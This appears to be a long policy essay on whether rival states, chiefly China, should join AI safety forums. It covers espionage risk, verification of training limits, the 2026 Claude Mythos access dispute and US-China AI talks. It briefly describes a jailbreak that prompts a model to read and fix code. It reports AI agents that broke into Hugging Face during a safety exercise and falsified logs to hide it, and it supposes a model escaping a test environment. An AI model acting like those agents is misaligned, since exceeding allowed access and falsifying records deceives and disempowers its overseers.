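These figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary. A serious leak would do 1,000 units of harm. A useful result, such as an agreement to report dangerous incidents, would be worth 500. The rival's attendance raises the chance of that result by two percentage points, so its expected benefit is 0.02 × 500 = 10.

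| | Added risk | Expected cost | Added chance of a result | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public session | 0.5 points | 5 | 2 points | 10 | Admit |
| Laboratory tour | 3 points | 30 | 2 points | 10 | Exclude |
| Public session, smaller gain | 0.5 points | 5 | 0.5 points | 2.5 | Exclude |

Attending the tour isn't worth the risk because the tour is dangerous. The public session in the last row is no more dangerous than before, but attending it isn't worth the risk either, because the rival's presence now achieves almost nothing. With these figures, attendance is worth the risk only if it raises the chance of a result by more than one percentage point at the public session, or more than six on the tour. Inviting a rival to a ceremony where nobody negotiates can therefore be harder to justify than it looks, even if the ceremony is quite safe.

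The decision also depends on whether the host considers the meeting as a whole or session by session. If the rival had to attend both the public session and the tour, for a combined benefit of 10, the expected harm would be 35 and the host should exclude it. If the public session alone produces the benefit, the host can admit the rival to that session and cancel its place on the tour, for a net gain of 5. Precautions can also change the answer. Escorts, covered screens and a shorter route might cut the tour's added risk from three points to 0.8, which would reduce its expected harm to 8.

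A standing body needs a separate calculation because the risk accumulates across meetings. If each meeting adds half a percentage point of risk and the meetings are independent, ten of them add about 4.9 points (1 − 0.995¹⁰), for an expected loss of 49. Meeting repeatedly may also make the participants more likely to agree on something, but the host can't assume this.

The rule leaves out several things a host would want to count. One benefit of inviting the rival is what the host learns about it. If other participants speak less freely in front of the rival, its attendance might lower the chance of a useful result, and the rule would then exclude it at any level of espionage risk. The loss from espionage probably also varies by session, because a guest in a laboratory could learn something much more damaging than a guest at a public speech.

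Nobody has reliable figures for any of this. A security service would probably estimate the added risk, and it takes the blame for a leak but not for talks that never happened. Diplomats would estimate the chance of a result, and they have the opposite incentive. If the security service can say only that a public session adds between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of risk, the expected harm is anywhere from 1 to 20, so a benefit of 10 could be larger or smaller than the harm. The host may then do better to focus on spare phones and a venue well away from the laboratory, which lower the risk whatever its true size.

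## What AI safety discussions can reveal about building AI

Spare phones and a distant venue don't protect information that forum members deliberately share with a rival. Delegates who only listen to the presentations and read the papers they receive may still learn something that helps their country build better AI. Berry promised to keep innovations out of the Bletchley talks, but researchers can't always separate them from safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly, which can make it both safer and more useful.

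How much a rival gains depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what could go wrong if rivals worked together on four areas of safety research. Co-author Yoshua Bengio also co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the group probably had some sympathy for cooperation from the start.

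### Four risks of working together

- Joint research could advance AI abilities worldwide. A safety technique may also make models more capable, or make them reliable enough for new uses. A country that wanted those gains to itself would lose them, and some research may be too dangerous to do even alone.

- It could advance the rival's abilities in particular. A country that is behind may gain more from the same result than the leader does, or learn from the people and equipment it gets access to for the project.

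- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.

- It could give a partner an opening for harm. The partner might hide a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both sides are building, or misuse computers that the other side has shared.

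A partner can cause all of this harm, except sabotage, without breaking any rule it agreed to. Vetting delegates for links to an intelligence service would not help.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Because the claim has already been made, designing a check usually doesn't require discovering anything new about the model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited members to certified sensors of an agreed resolution when they flew over each other's territory. But building a check into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a partner could plant a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall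 and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a company's safety plan should contain or when it should report an accident. Negotiators mostly write down what everyone already knows, without access to each other's systems. They may even be able to agree on standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without describing their own defences. The danger is political, because a state can push for wording that favours its own companies, though Bucknall and colleagues agree with Sheehan and Feldgoise that Chinese misuse of standard-setting is the exception.

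Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot probably reveals little, and the International Network used both in a trial exercise. A shared computer cluster is riskier, because a member could tamper with it or use it to build something harmful. Bucknall and colleagues thought that a rival would find it hard to gain a large lead unnoticed on a shared system. That reassurance applies more to a cluster than to software, which a member can copy and use at home.

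Evaluations are difficult mainly because of elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out abilities a model doesn't show when asked plainly. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers use this instruction to find the limits of what a model can do, and developers have built it into some products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of hacking skill can expose sensitive knowledge about cyberattacks, and joint testing may give the partner privileged access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues see much less danger in tests for false or biased answers, or in research on why evaluations are unreliable.

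These verdicts rest on judgement rather than measurement, and they compare only risks. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess which areas would bring the greatest benefits, and they warned against reading their results as a reason to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. The missing comparison of benefits matters to a host because some topics are safe only because they contain nothing new. Governments that agree on a definition of an AI incident gain a common language, but none of them learns how to make a model safer. Security officials would often be least willing to share the knowledge that would most improve a careless rival's testing.

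*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looked for areas of overlap between the two countries where talks could be productive. A topic that suits such talks can still be too dangerous to discuss in detail. Both governments worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, but neither is likely to show the other its best methods of testing for them.

### Sorting a forum's agenda

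In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A host can likewise check, for each agenda item, whether members can explain the safety measure without explaining how to build what it protects against.

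By that test, and by the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, a typical agenda would sort roughly as follows.

| Topic | What a rival could gain | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI incident | Almost nothing | Low |
| How safety institutes are organised | An idea of who does what, much of it already public | Low |
| Reviews of published research | A summary of what it could read anyway | Low |
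| Safety plans and risk thresholds | A list of the abilities other governments fear most | Low to medium |
| Reports of particular incidents | A weakness it could exploit until somebody fixes it | Medium |
| Results of cyber or biological evaluations | Knowledge of where a model gives real help, and where it still fails | High |
| Methods of drawing out hidden abilities | Better performance from its own models | High |
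| Access to unreleased models | The abilities themselves | High |

How much a topic reveals depends on the level of detail. Suppose a tester finds that a model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks when asked plainly, but 60% when it has extra software tools and can try each task 50 times. If she tells a rival only that the model is dangerous, the rival learns to be careful. If she gives the figures, it learns roughly how far behind it is. If she explains the method, its engineers can try it the same afternoon.

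Withholding the method is also risky. The rival's testers might use only plain prompts, see a score of 10% and approve their model's release, after which someone else finds a way to reach 60%. Members could reduce this risk by telling the rival that its tests should allow tools and repeated attempts, without describing the particular tools that worked. The planned US-China exchange on model testing could fall almost anywhere in the table, depending on how much the testers share.

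The sensitivity of information also changes over time. A method that a university will publish next month isn't worth protecting for long, and the details of an incident are less sensitive once the company has fixed the fault behind it. But a harmless evaluation of last year's model may become a guide to misusing this year's more capable one. A standing body would therefore have to review its list regularly.

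### The refusal over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to Claude Mythos, the bug-finding model it had withheld from the public. Semafor, a news site, mentioned the refusal briefly in May, crediting the New York Times. Semafor did not report who asked for access or in what setting.

Access to a model gives a rival state more than a discussion of it does. Anthropic had already said publicly what Mythos could do, so Chinese officials had been warned. With access, they could also have used its abilities without knowing how Anthropic built it. A US official later said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in classified American government systems within hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A Chinese agency could have used Mythos against American networks, or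 collected its answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

Chinese officials appear to have seen the refusal as a threat. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported, citing unnamed sources, that they feared someone would use such models as offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. Their question is reasonable because a model that finds flaws is just as useful to the people who repair them. A forum could meet part of that need without sharing the model, by passing on flaws in software that both countries use, along with the repairs. Members would still want to repair their own systems before telling a rival about the flaws.

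Anthropic had other reasons to refuse. In May it published a policy paper that, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, made the case for "freezing China out of the AI race as much as possible". It also competes with Chinese companies. So its refusal is weaker evidence of how dangerous access would have been than a neutral testing body's refusal would be.

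### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the US government had ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order went much further than a ban on Chinese officials. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

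Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards against use for hacking. The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Officials had described to the company a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any faults. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

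David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different account, saying that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House had acted partly on suspicion that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. That claim came from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access.

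On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The model had been fully suspended for two weeks.

The order shows the risk of excluding people by nationality. DW, citing the New York Times, reported that the order could have stopped Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the models. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch. Read literally, the order barred the institute's British testers as well as any Chinese intruder, even though an ally's testers are among the people most likely to find the next jailbreak. A safety forum with a similar rule would have trouble holding any joint tests.

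The dispute also shows how little agreement there is about what counts as sensitive. Testers at a meeting of safety institutes would want to compare findings like jailbreaks. Anthropic considered this jailbreak minor, while the government considered it serious enough to justify cutting off every foreigner. If a company and its own government can't agree on one finding, a dozen governments will probably need rules about who decides what is sensitive before they exchange any findings.

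### Transparency and security

Sharing becomes harder when governments want to limit AI development as well as discuss it, because each will want proof that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such proof can be difficult to give. Each side must see enough to detect cheating, but inspections also reveal other things. If they reveal too much, the inspecting state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the monitored state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

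After the Gulf War, inspectors could not search Iraq thoroughly for weapons without also learning how to get past Saddam Hussein's guards. The agency that hid his weapons programmes also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. At the time, Washington was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this problem. That is hard to prove, but their explanation of Iraq's behaviour is persuasive.

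Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies and reporters could see them under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. An AI power might likewise refuse access to hide a weakness, such as poor security at its laboratories or a model less capable than it had claimed.

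Better-designed inspections can verify compliance while revealing less about the technology. When the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

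Coe and Vaynman express the minimum as an inequality. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, monitoring deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that the cheater stands to lose, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. Success reveals the cheating, so λ also appears on the left.

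### A limit on training runs

Two rival governments might agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists checking compliance with such a limit as one of three main goals, along with locating the computers and confirming that evaluation results are authentic.

In an invented example, secret training has a 10% chance of succeeding each quarter, and success is worth 100 units. An attempt uses 2 units, and exposure forfeits a deal worth 20. The expected net gain from cheating is therefore 8 units (0.10 × 100 − 2), so deterrence requires at least a 40% chance of exposure (8 ÷ 20). Success itself exposes the cheat, which provides 10 percentage points. Monitors must provide the other 30 by catching a third of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded, which make up 90% of cases.

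| Monitoring | Unfinished attempts caught each quarter | What else the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and chip sales | 10% | Little that it did not know |
| Inspectors count chips, and sealed meters record the size of each job | 45% | Where the chips are and how the site is guarded |
| Inspectors read the code and training records | 95% | How to train the model |

Suppose also that monitoring that catches more than 60% of cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather use the information to overtake its rival. The acceptable range is then 33% to 60%. The meters fall within this range, satellites below it and full access above it. But if faster progress doubled the chance of successful cheating to 20%, the monitors would have to catch 87.5%, and no arrangement in the table would satisfy both governments.

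AI may be harder to monitor than missiles. War on the Rocks, applying Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, notes that monitoring is hardest where inspectors enter sites that mix banned and permitted work, and a large data centre can do both on the same chips. What inspectors learn at a missile base mostly helps someone attack it, while AI training records could help the inspecting country build what the agreement limits.

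Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new verification tools could make rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that, as of early 2025, the leading version still needed enormous amounts of extra computing and did not conceal a model's architecture. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country has complied would avoid this problem, if both sides trusted the inspector.

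Rival states can develop verification tools together before either has to allow their use on its own systems. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them reach arms-control agreements. This is why Bucknall and colleagues can recommend research on verification while acknowledging that inspectors in a data centre would see sensitive information. A forum that included a rival's engineers in such research would show them the verification tools, but not the AI models those tools are meant to check.

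Governments could also settle for lighter oversight. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, considers this the most feasible approach for AI, with several compliance measures but no very intrusive inspections. It bases this approach on the lighter monitoring that states often use for less dangerous weapons. Such oversight suits reporting rules better than a cap on training, because one hidden violation of a cap could matter a great deal.

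NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that inspectors can't count and cap like weapons, and that China gains most from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. Chips are fairly easy to count, though it is much harder to tell what they are being used for. The point about China is harder to answer, because a country that expects to win a race has less to gain from stopping it. If the deal in the example were worth 10 units instead of 20, the monitors would have to catch 78% of unfinished attempts, well above what the monitored country could allow.

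## What China did in the AI talks it joined

Chinese officials have taken part in four international AI summits since 2023 and have held talks on AI with the American government since 2024. Supporters of admitting them expected this contact to lead China to accept rules it had helped write and to take the dangers of AI more seriously. The summits produced hardly any rules, so there is little evidence on whether China would accept them. Chinese policy on the dangers did change, but it is hard to tell how much taking part contributed.

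### Four summits

In this table, a text counts as stronger if it names particular dangers or gives governments a task that others can check.

| Summit | China's representative | Did China sign? | Who else stayed out | Strength of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Nobody refused publicly | Strong warning, no duties. Ten countries and the EU agreed on testing without China |
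| Seoul, May 2024 | Listed as a government, with no delegate named | No | Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley | Stronger than Bletchley |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Yes | The United States and Britain refused | Weaker than Seoul |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Officials, without Xi Jinping | Yes | Neither the United States nor Britain | Weaker than Seoul |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. A summit can therefore use serious language about danger with a Chinese delegation present. But the declaration left each government to decide what to do about the risks, and China was not part of the agreement on testing models, which went further.

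The Seoul summit is the most useful of the four cases because China took part and other governments reached agreements without it. In a joint statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a frontier model would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China signed neither that statement nor the leaders' declaration from the day before.

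This counts against the fear of obstruction. A summit doesn't need unanimity, so the ministers who agreed could publish a text in their own names, and China's refusal meant only that it had one fewer signature. It also counts against the co-creator argument, at least in its simplest form, because China had signed at Bletchley and joined the follow-up but still didn't sign the first text that pointed towards a specific limit.

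Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul. If the hosts had barred everyone from China, and not just its officials, they would have lost that signature.

At the Paris summit, China was among 58 countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement set out general principles on subjects such as access for poorer countries and AI's energy use. Britain complained that it did too little about global governance and national security.

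The French hosts are a more likely cause of the weak Paris text than China, though critics could take it as proof that China waters texts down. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment and practical uses. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned in his speech against "excessive regulation" and working with authoritarian regimes. China sent a more senior delegate to Paris than to Bletchley or Seoul, even though Paris gave safety less attention, but a meeting of heads of state would call for a higher rank anyway.

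More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It consisted of voluntary initiatives on subjects such as skills and access to AI. Before the summit, the United States had withheld its support from the new edition of the International AI Safety Report.

China and the United States have therefore each signed three of the four main declarations. The tally is a poor guide to how seriously either government takes safety, because governments choose what to sign. China's presence might weaken texts, or China might sign only those that commit it to little. Seoul fits the second explanation better, since China was invited and the text was stronger. Four summits with four different hosts are too few to show which explanation is right.

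### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese state radio called the exchange thorough, professional and constructive, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Chinese side said it was ready to work with other countries on a global framework and standards, and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

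Singer judges that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress" and blames the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. The two countries held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, and it is the clearest commitment on AI that both have put in writing. Nobody has shown that the two governments' first AI talks, in Geneva, led to the agreement, and the leaders could have agreed on one sentence without them.

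The Geneva talks are also weak evidence for excluding Chinese officials. The trouble began before the meeting, because the two governments had not settled what to discuss or who should attend. For the next attempt, Singer wanted a narrow agenda that started with how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the fault. They would withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of fields such as biology. He also wanted American officials to consult the leading AI companies beforehand to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets.

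### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments were supposed to hold at least one session before Xi's visit to Washington in September. By the middle of that month, Trump was accusing China of stirring up opposition to data centres in the United States, the Los Angeles Times reported. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that a session before the visit looked "entirely unlikely" and that he thought a stalemate suited both presidents "just fine".

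His forecast was outdated within days, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Beijing described the exchange as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 24 September, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesman, had called it the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations.

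At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the channel for reporting AI incidents, though their accounts differed slightly. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

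Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and keep human judgement in control of the technology. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as subjects for the talks.

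China did not join the agreement on model testing at Bletchley. Three years later, an American government far more suspicious of international rules planned to discuss testing with China directly. Comparing testing methods is a smaller step than testing models together, but it is closer to the sensitive work than anything China has discussed at a summit.

The dialogue could repeat the problem from Geneva because its leaders, Bessent for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, also run the trade talks. They may find it hard to keep tariffs and chips out of the AI sessions. Singer thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. On the other hand, Bessent and He have far more authority than the delegates in Geneva had, and they can discuss AI regularly because they already meet regularly on trade.

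### Has the dialogue met?

Beijing counts one meeting of the dialogue, in September. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, He Lifeng and Bessent chaired that session, agreed to set up the incident channel and planned another round by the end of the year. The White House also referred to a "next" meeting by November, which implies an earlier one. But Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, described the November talks as the first session.

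On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. By 21 November the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and their teams were working out the agenda and participants, United Daily News reported.

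Unlike in 2024, the session kept its date. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Beijing could easily have cancelled the session in protest, but preparations were still going ahead five days later.

The incident channel was less advanced. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing it, and by late that month neither had announced that it was working or had been used. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had defined which incidents would count or what one side would tell the other.

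Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and assign technical staff to do it. He thought a likely trigger for such a report would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Similar incidents have already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

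Other experts would set the threshold differently. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

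Triolo also said how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Suppose an American laboratory finds that its model has escaped a test environment. If the laboratory tells the US government, and the US government tells the Chinese government, a Chinese company may learn something about the model and a Chinese intelligence agency may learn about a weakness in the laboratory's security. That risk gives the laboratory a reason to decide the incident was too minor to report. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to share only where an escaped model has gone and how to stop it.

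### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that their understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions was one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The understanding is vaguer than it sounds. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because a single drone strike may not count as a major action. The word "involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen, and who therefore has little control over the decision.

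In Xinhua's account, as quoted by Rediff, Xi spoke about human control of AI in general and did not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's public-radio report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

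Neither government put the understanding in writing, as VOA noted, although they could agree on a text when they wanted one. After a three-way meeting the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). That sentence is decades old, so repeating it was easier than writing a new rule on AI would have been.

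China does endorse statements on military AI when they commit it to little. Also in November, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site relaying a South China Morning Post report. But in September 2024, at a separate conference on military AI in Seoul, China declined to endorse a more detailed document that about 60 countries supported.

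Both armed forces also have a reason to interpret the understanding loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

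### Why Chinese leaders began to worry

Chan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi mentioned the loss of control over technology as a risk in a prominent speech in July 2026, and that the subject has been appearing more often in official documents. In September, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

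Some of this concern dates from at least two years before Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit, so attending summits cannot have caused all of it. A 2019 white paper from China's cybersecurity standards committee raised the concern that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves. The Carnegie Endowment describes an early paper and lectures on catastrophic risk by Gao Wen, one of China's most influential computer scientists. It traces the first hint of such concerns in official policy to September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI.

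Matt Sheehan told the China Media Project, a media research group, that from 2021 to mid-2023 the Chinese government mostly treated AI regulation as a way to manage public opinion. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the science ministry was the only part of the government to mention safety issues such as the loss of human control. Sheehan saw a "huge change" over roughly the next year and a half. The Bletchley summit fell within that period, but so did ChatGPT's success and the rush by Chinese companies to build rivals, so judging by timing alone, either could explain the change.

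The shift in the state security ministry's warnings is easier to date. One of its earlier notices listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation (Cai, *China’s spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*). In July 2025 the ministry said that malicious people could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" by using it to spread disinformation and steal data (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). Both warnings were about what people might do to China with AI, but by September 2026 the spy chief was warning about the AI itself.

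Only one of the four summits, New Delhi, took place between those last two warnings, and it was mainly about AI's economic uses. In the same period, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Chan said that China was watching such incidents "very closely". These events explain the new warning much better than the summit does.

The minister had already written about AI in a 2025 essay on national security, which discussed the technology's risks and repeated the slogan that it should be "safe, reliable and controllable". AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, took the slogan as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. The Carnegie Endowment is more cautious, noting that Party leaders had used the same words for years in contexts where "controllable" seemed to mean that China should control its own technology instead of depending on foreigners.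 The essay is therefore weak evidence that the minister was already worried about losing control of AI in 2025.

Chinese officials may also find it useful to express concern. Chan thought China was becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind American companies. A country that is behind gains from a slowdown, whether or not it fears the technology. But in the same week as the spy chief's article, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering" over AI. If the Chinese government simply wanted to frighten Americans into slowing down, it probably would not have criticized Washington for spreading fear.

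Chinese AI policy also depends on domestic politics. The Carnegie Endowment connects swings in the policy to the economy. In the years after 2017, when Beijing saw AI as a new source of growth, the government invested heavily and regulated very little. An article in Lawfare argues that companies, scientists and the public can contribute to China's AI debate but cannot put independent pressure on the state. If so, foreigners can change Chinese policy only by persuading people inside the system or giving them arguments to use there.

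That is roughly the best case for attendance. But the Carnegie Endowment credits the inclusion of leading Chinese AI figures, who need not be officials, so inviting scientists might have had much the same effect. Exclusion may also have had an effect, since China launched CnAISDA three months after the International Network first met without Chinese participation.

Most plausibly, Chinese scientists were worried first, advances in AI made their worries harder to dismiss, and meetings abroad gave the scientists some standing at home. The meetings probably made a real but small contribution, and no known Chinese rule can be traced to a conversation an official had at a summit.

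For comparison, Trump had long argued that regulating AI would help China, then announced joint guardrails the day after meeting Xi. The meeting may not have caused the change. KJZZ pointed out that he was also facing a growing number of technology outages, over which he had replaced the White House's cyber director. Alarming events at home can change a leader's position on AI without any influence from foreign officials.

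### Signatures and conduct

China has taken some practical steps since 2023. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), a standards roadmap published that year showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Chinese laboratories now run their own tests for extreme risks. The Los Angeles Times noted that China already had a process for governing the release of advanced models when the Trump administration came to support one in the summer of 2026.

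AI Safety in China summarised a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority. The think tank thought the danger unlikely in the near term. It also tested AI coding models and found that most did too little to stop people from using them for cyberattacks. Chinese testers are evidently willing to publish bad results about Chinese models, which is a change in conduct, but developers had not yet acted on the risks their government had acknowledged at Bletchley.

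Chinese officials can also sign a text on safety and mean something different by "safety" than other signatories do. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, released AI safety standards that include the party's control of information, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Work on them had begun by February 2024, about three months after the Bletchley summit. Chinese companies signed their own safety pledge in December 2024, when they must have known the standards were coming. A developer that removed both bomb-making instructions and criticism of the party from its model could claim to be honouring everything it had signed.

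None of the declarations that China signed included a way to check what it did afterwards. The incident channel would be a better test of China's conduct because, if a Chinese AI agent got into an American hospital's network, Washington would know whether Beijing had sent a warning.

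## What happened in AI forums that left a rival out

Some governments have also built an AI safety forum that leaves out China, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has worked without Chinese officials for two years, so if excluding a rival makes better technical work possible, the network's record should show some evidence of it. China has since launched a counterpart to the institutes and an international organisation of its own, and opponents of exclusion can cite both as harmful results.

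### Why China was not a founding member

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their safety institutes. China was not among them, according to *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests* (Landi, 2024). Germany and Italy signed the agreement, but neither was on the list of members Washington announced in September. Kenya, which had not signed, became a founding member of the network alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

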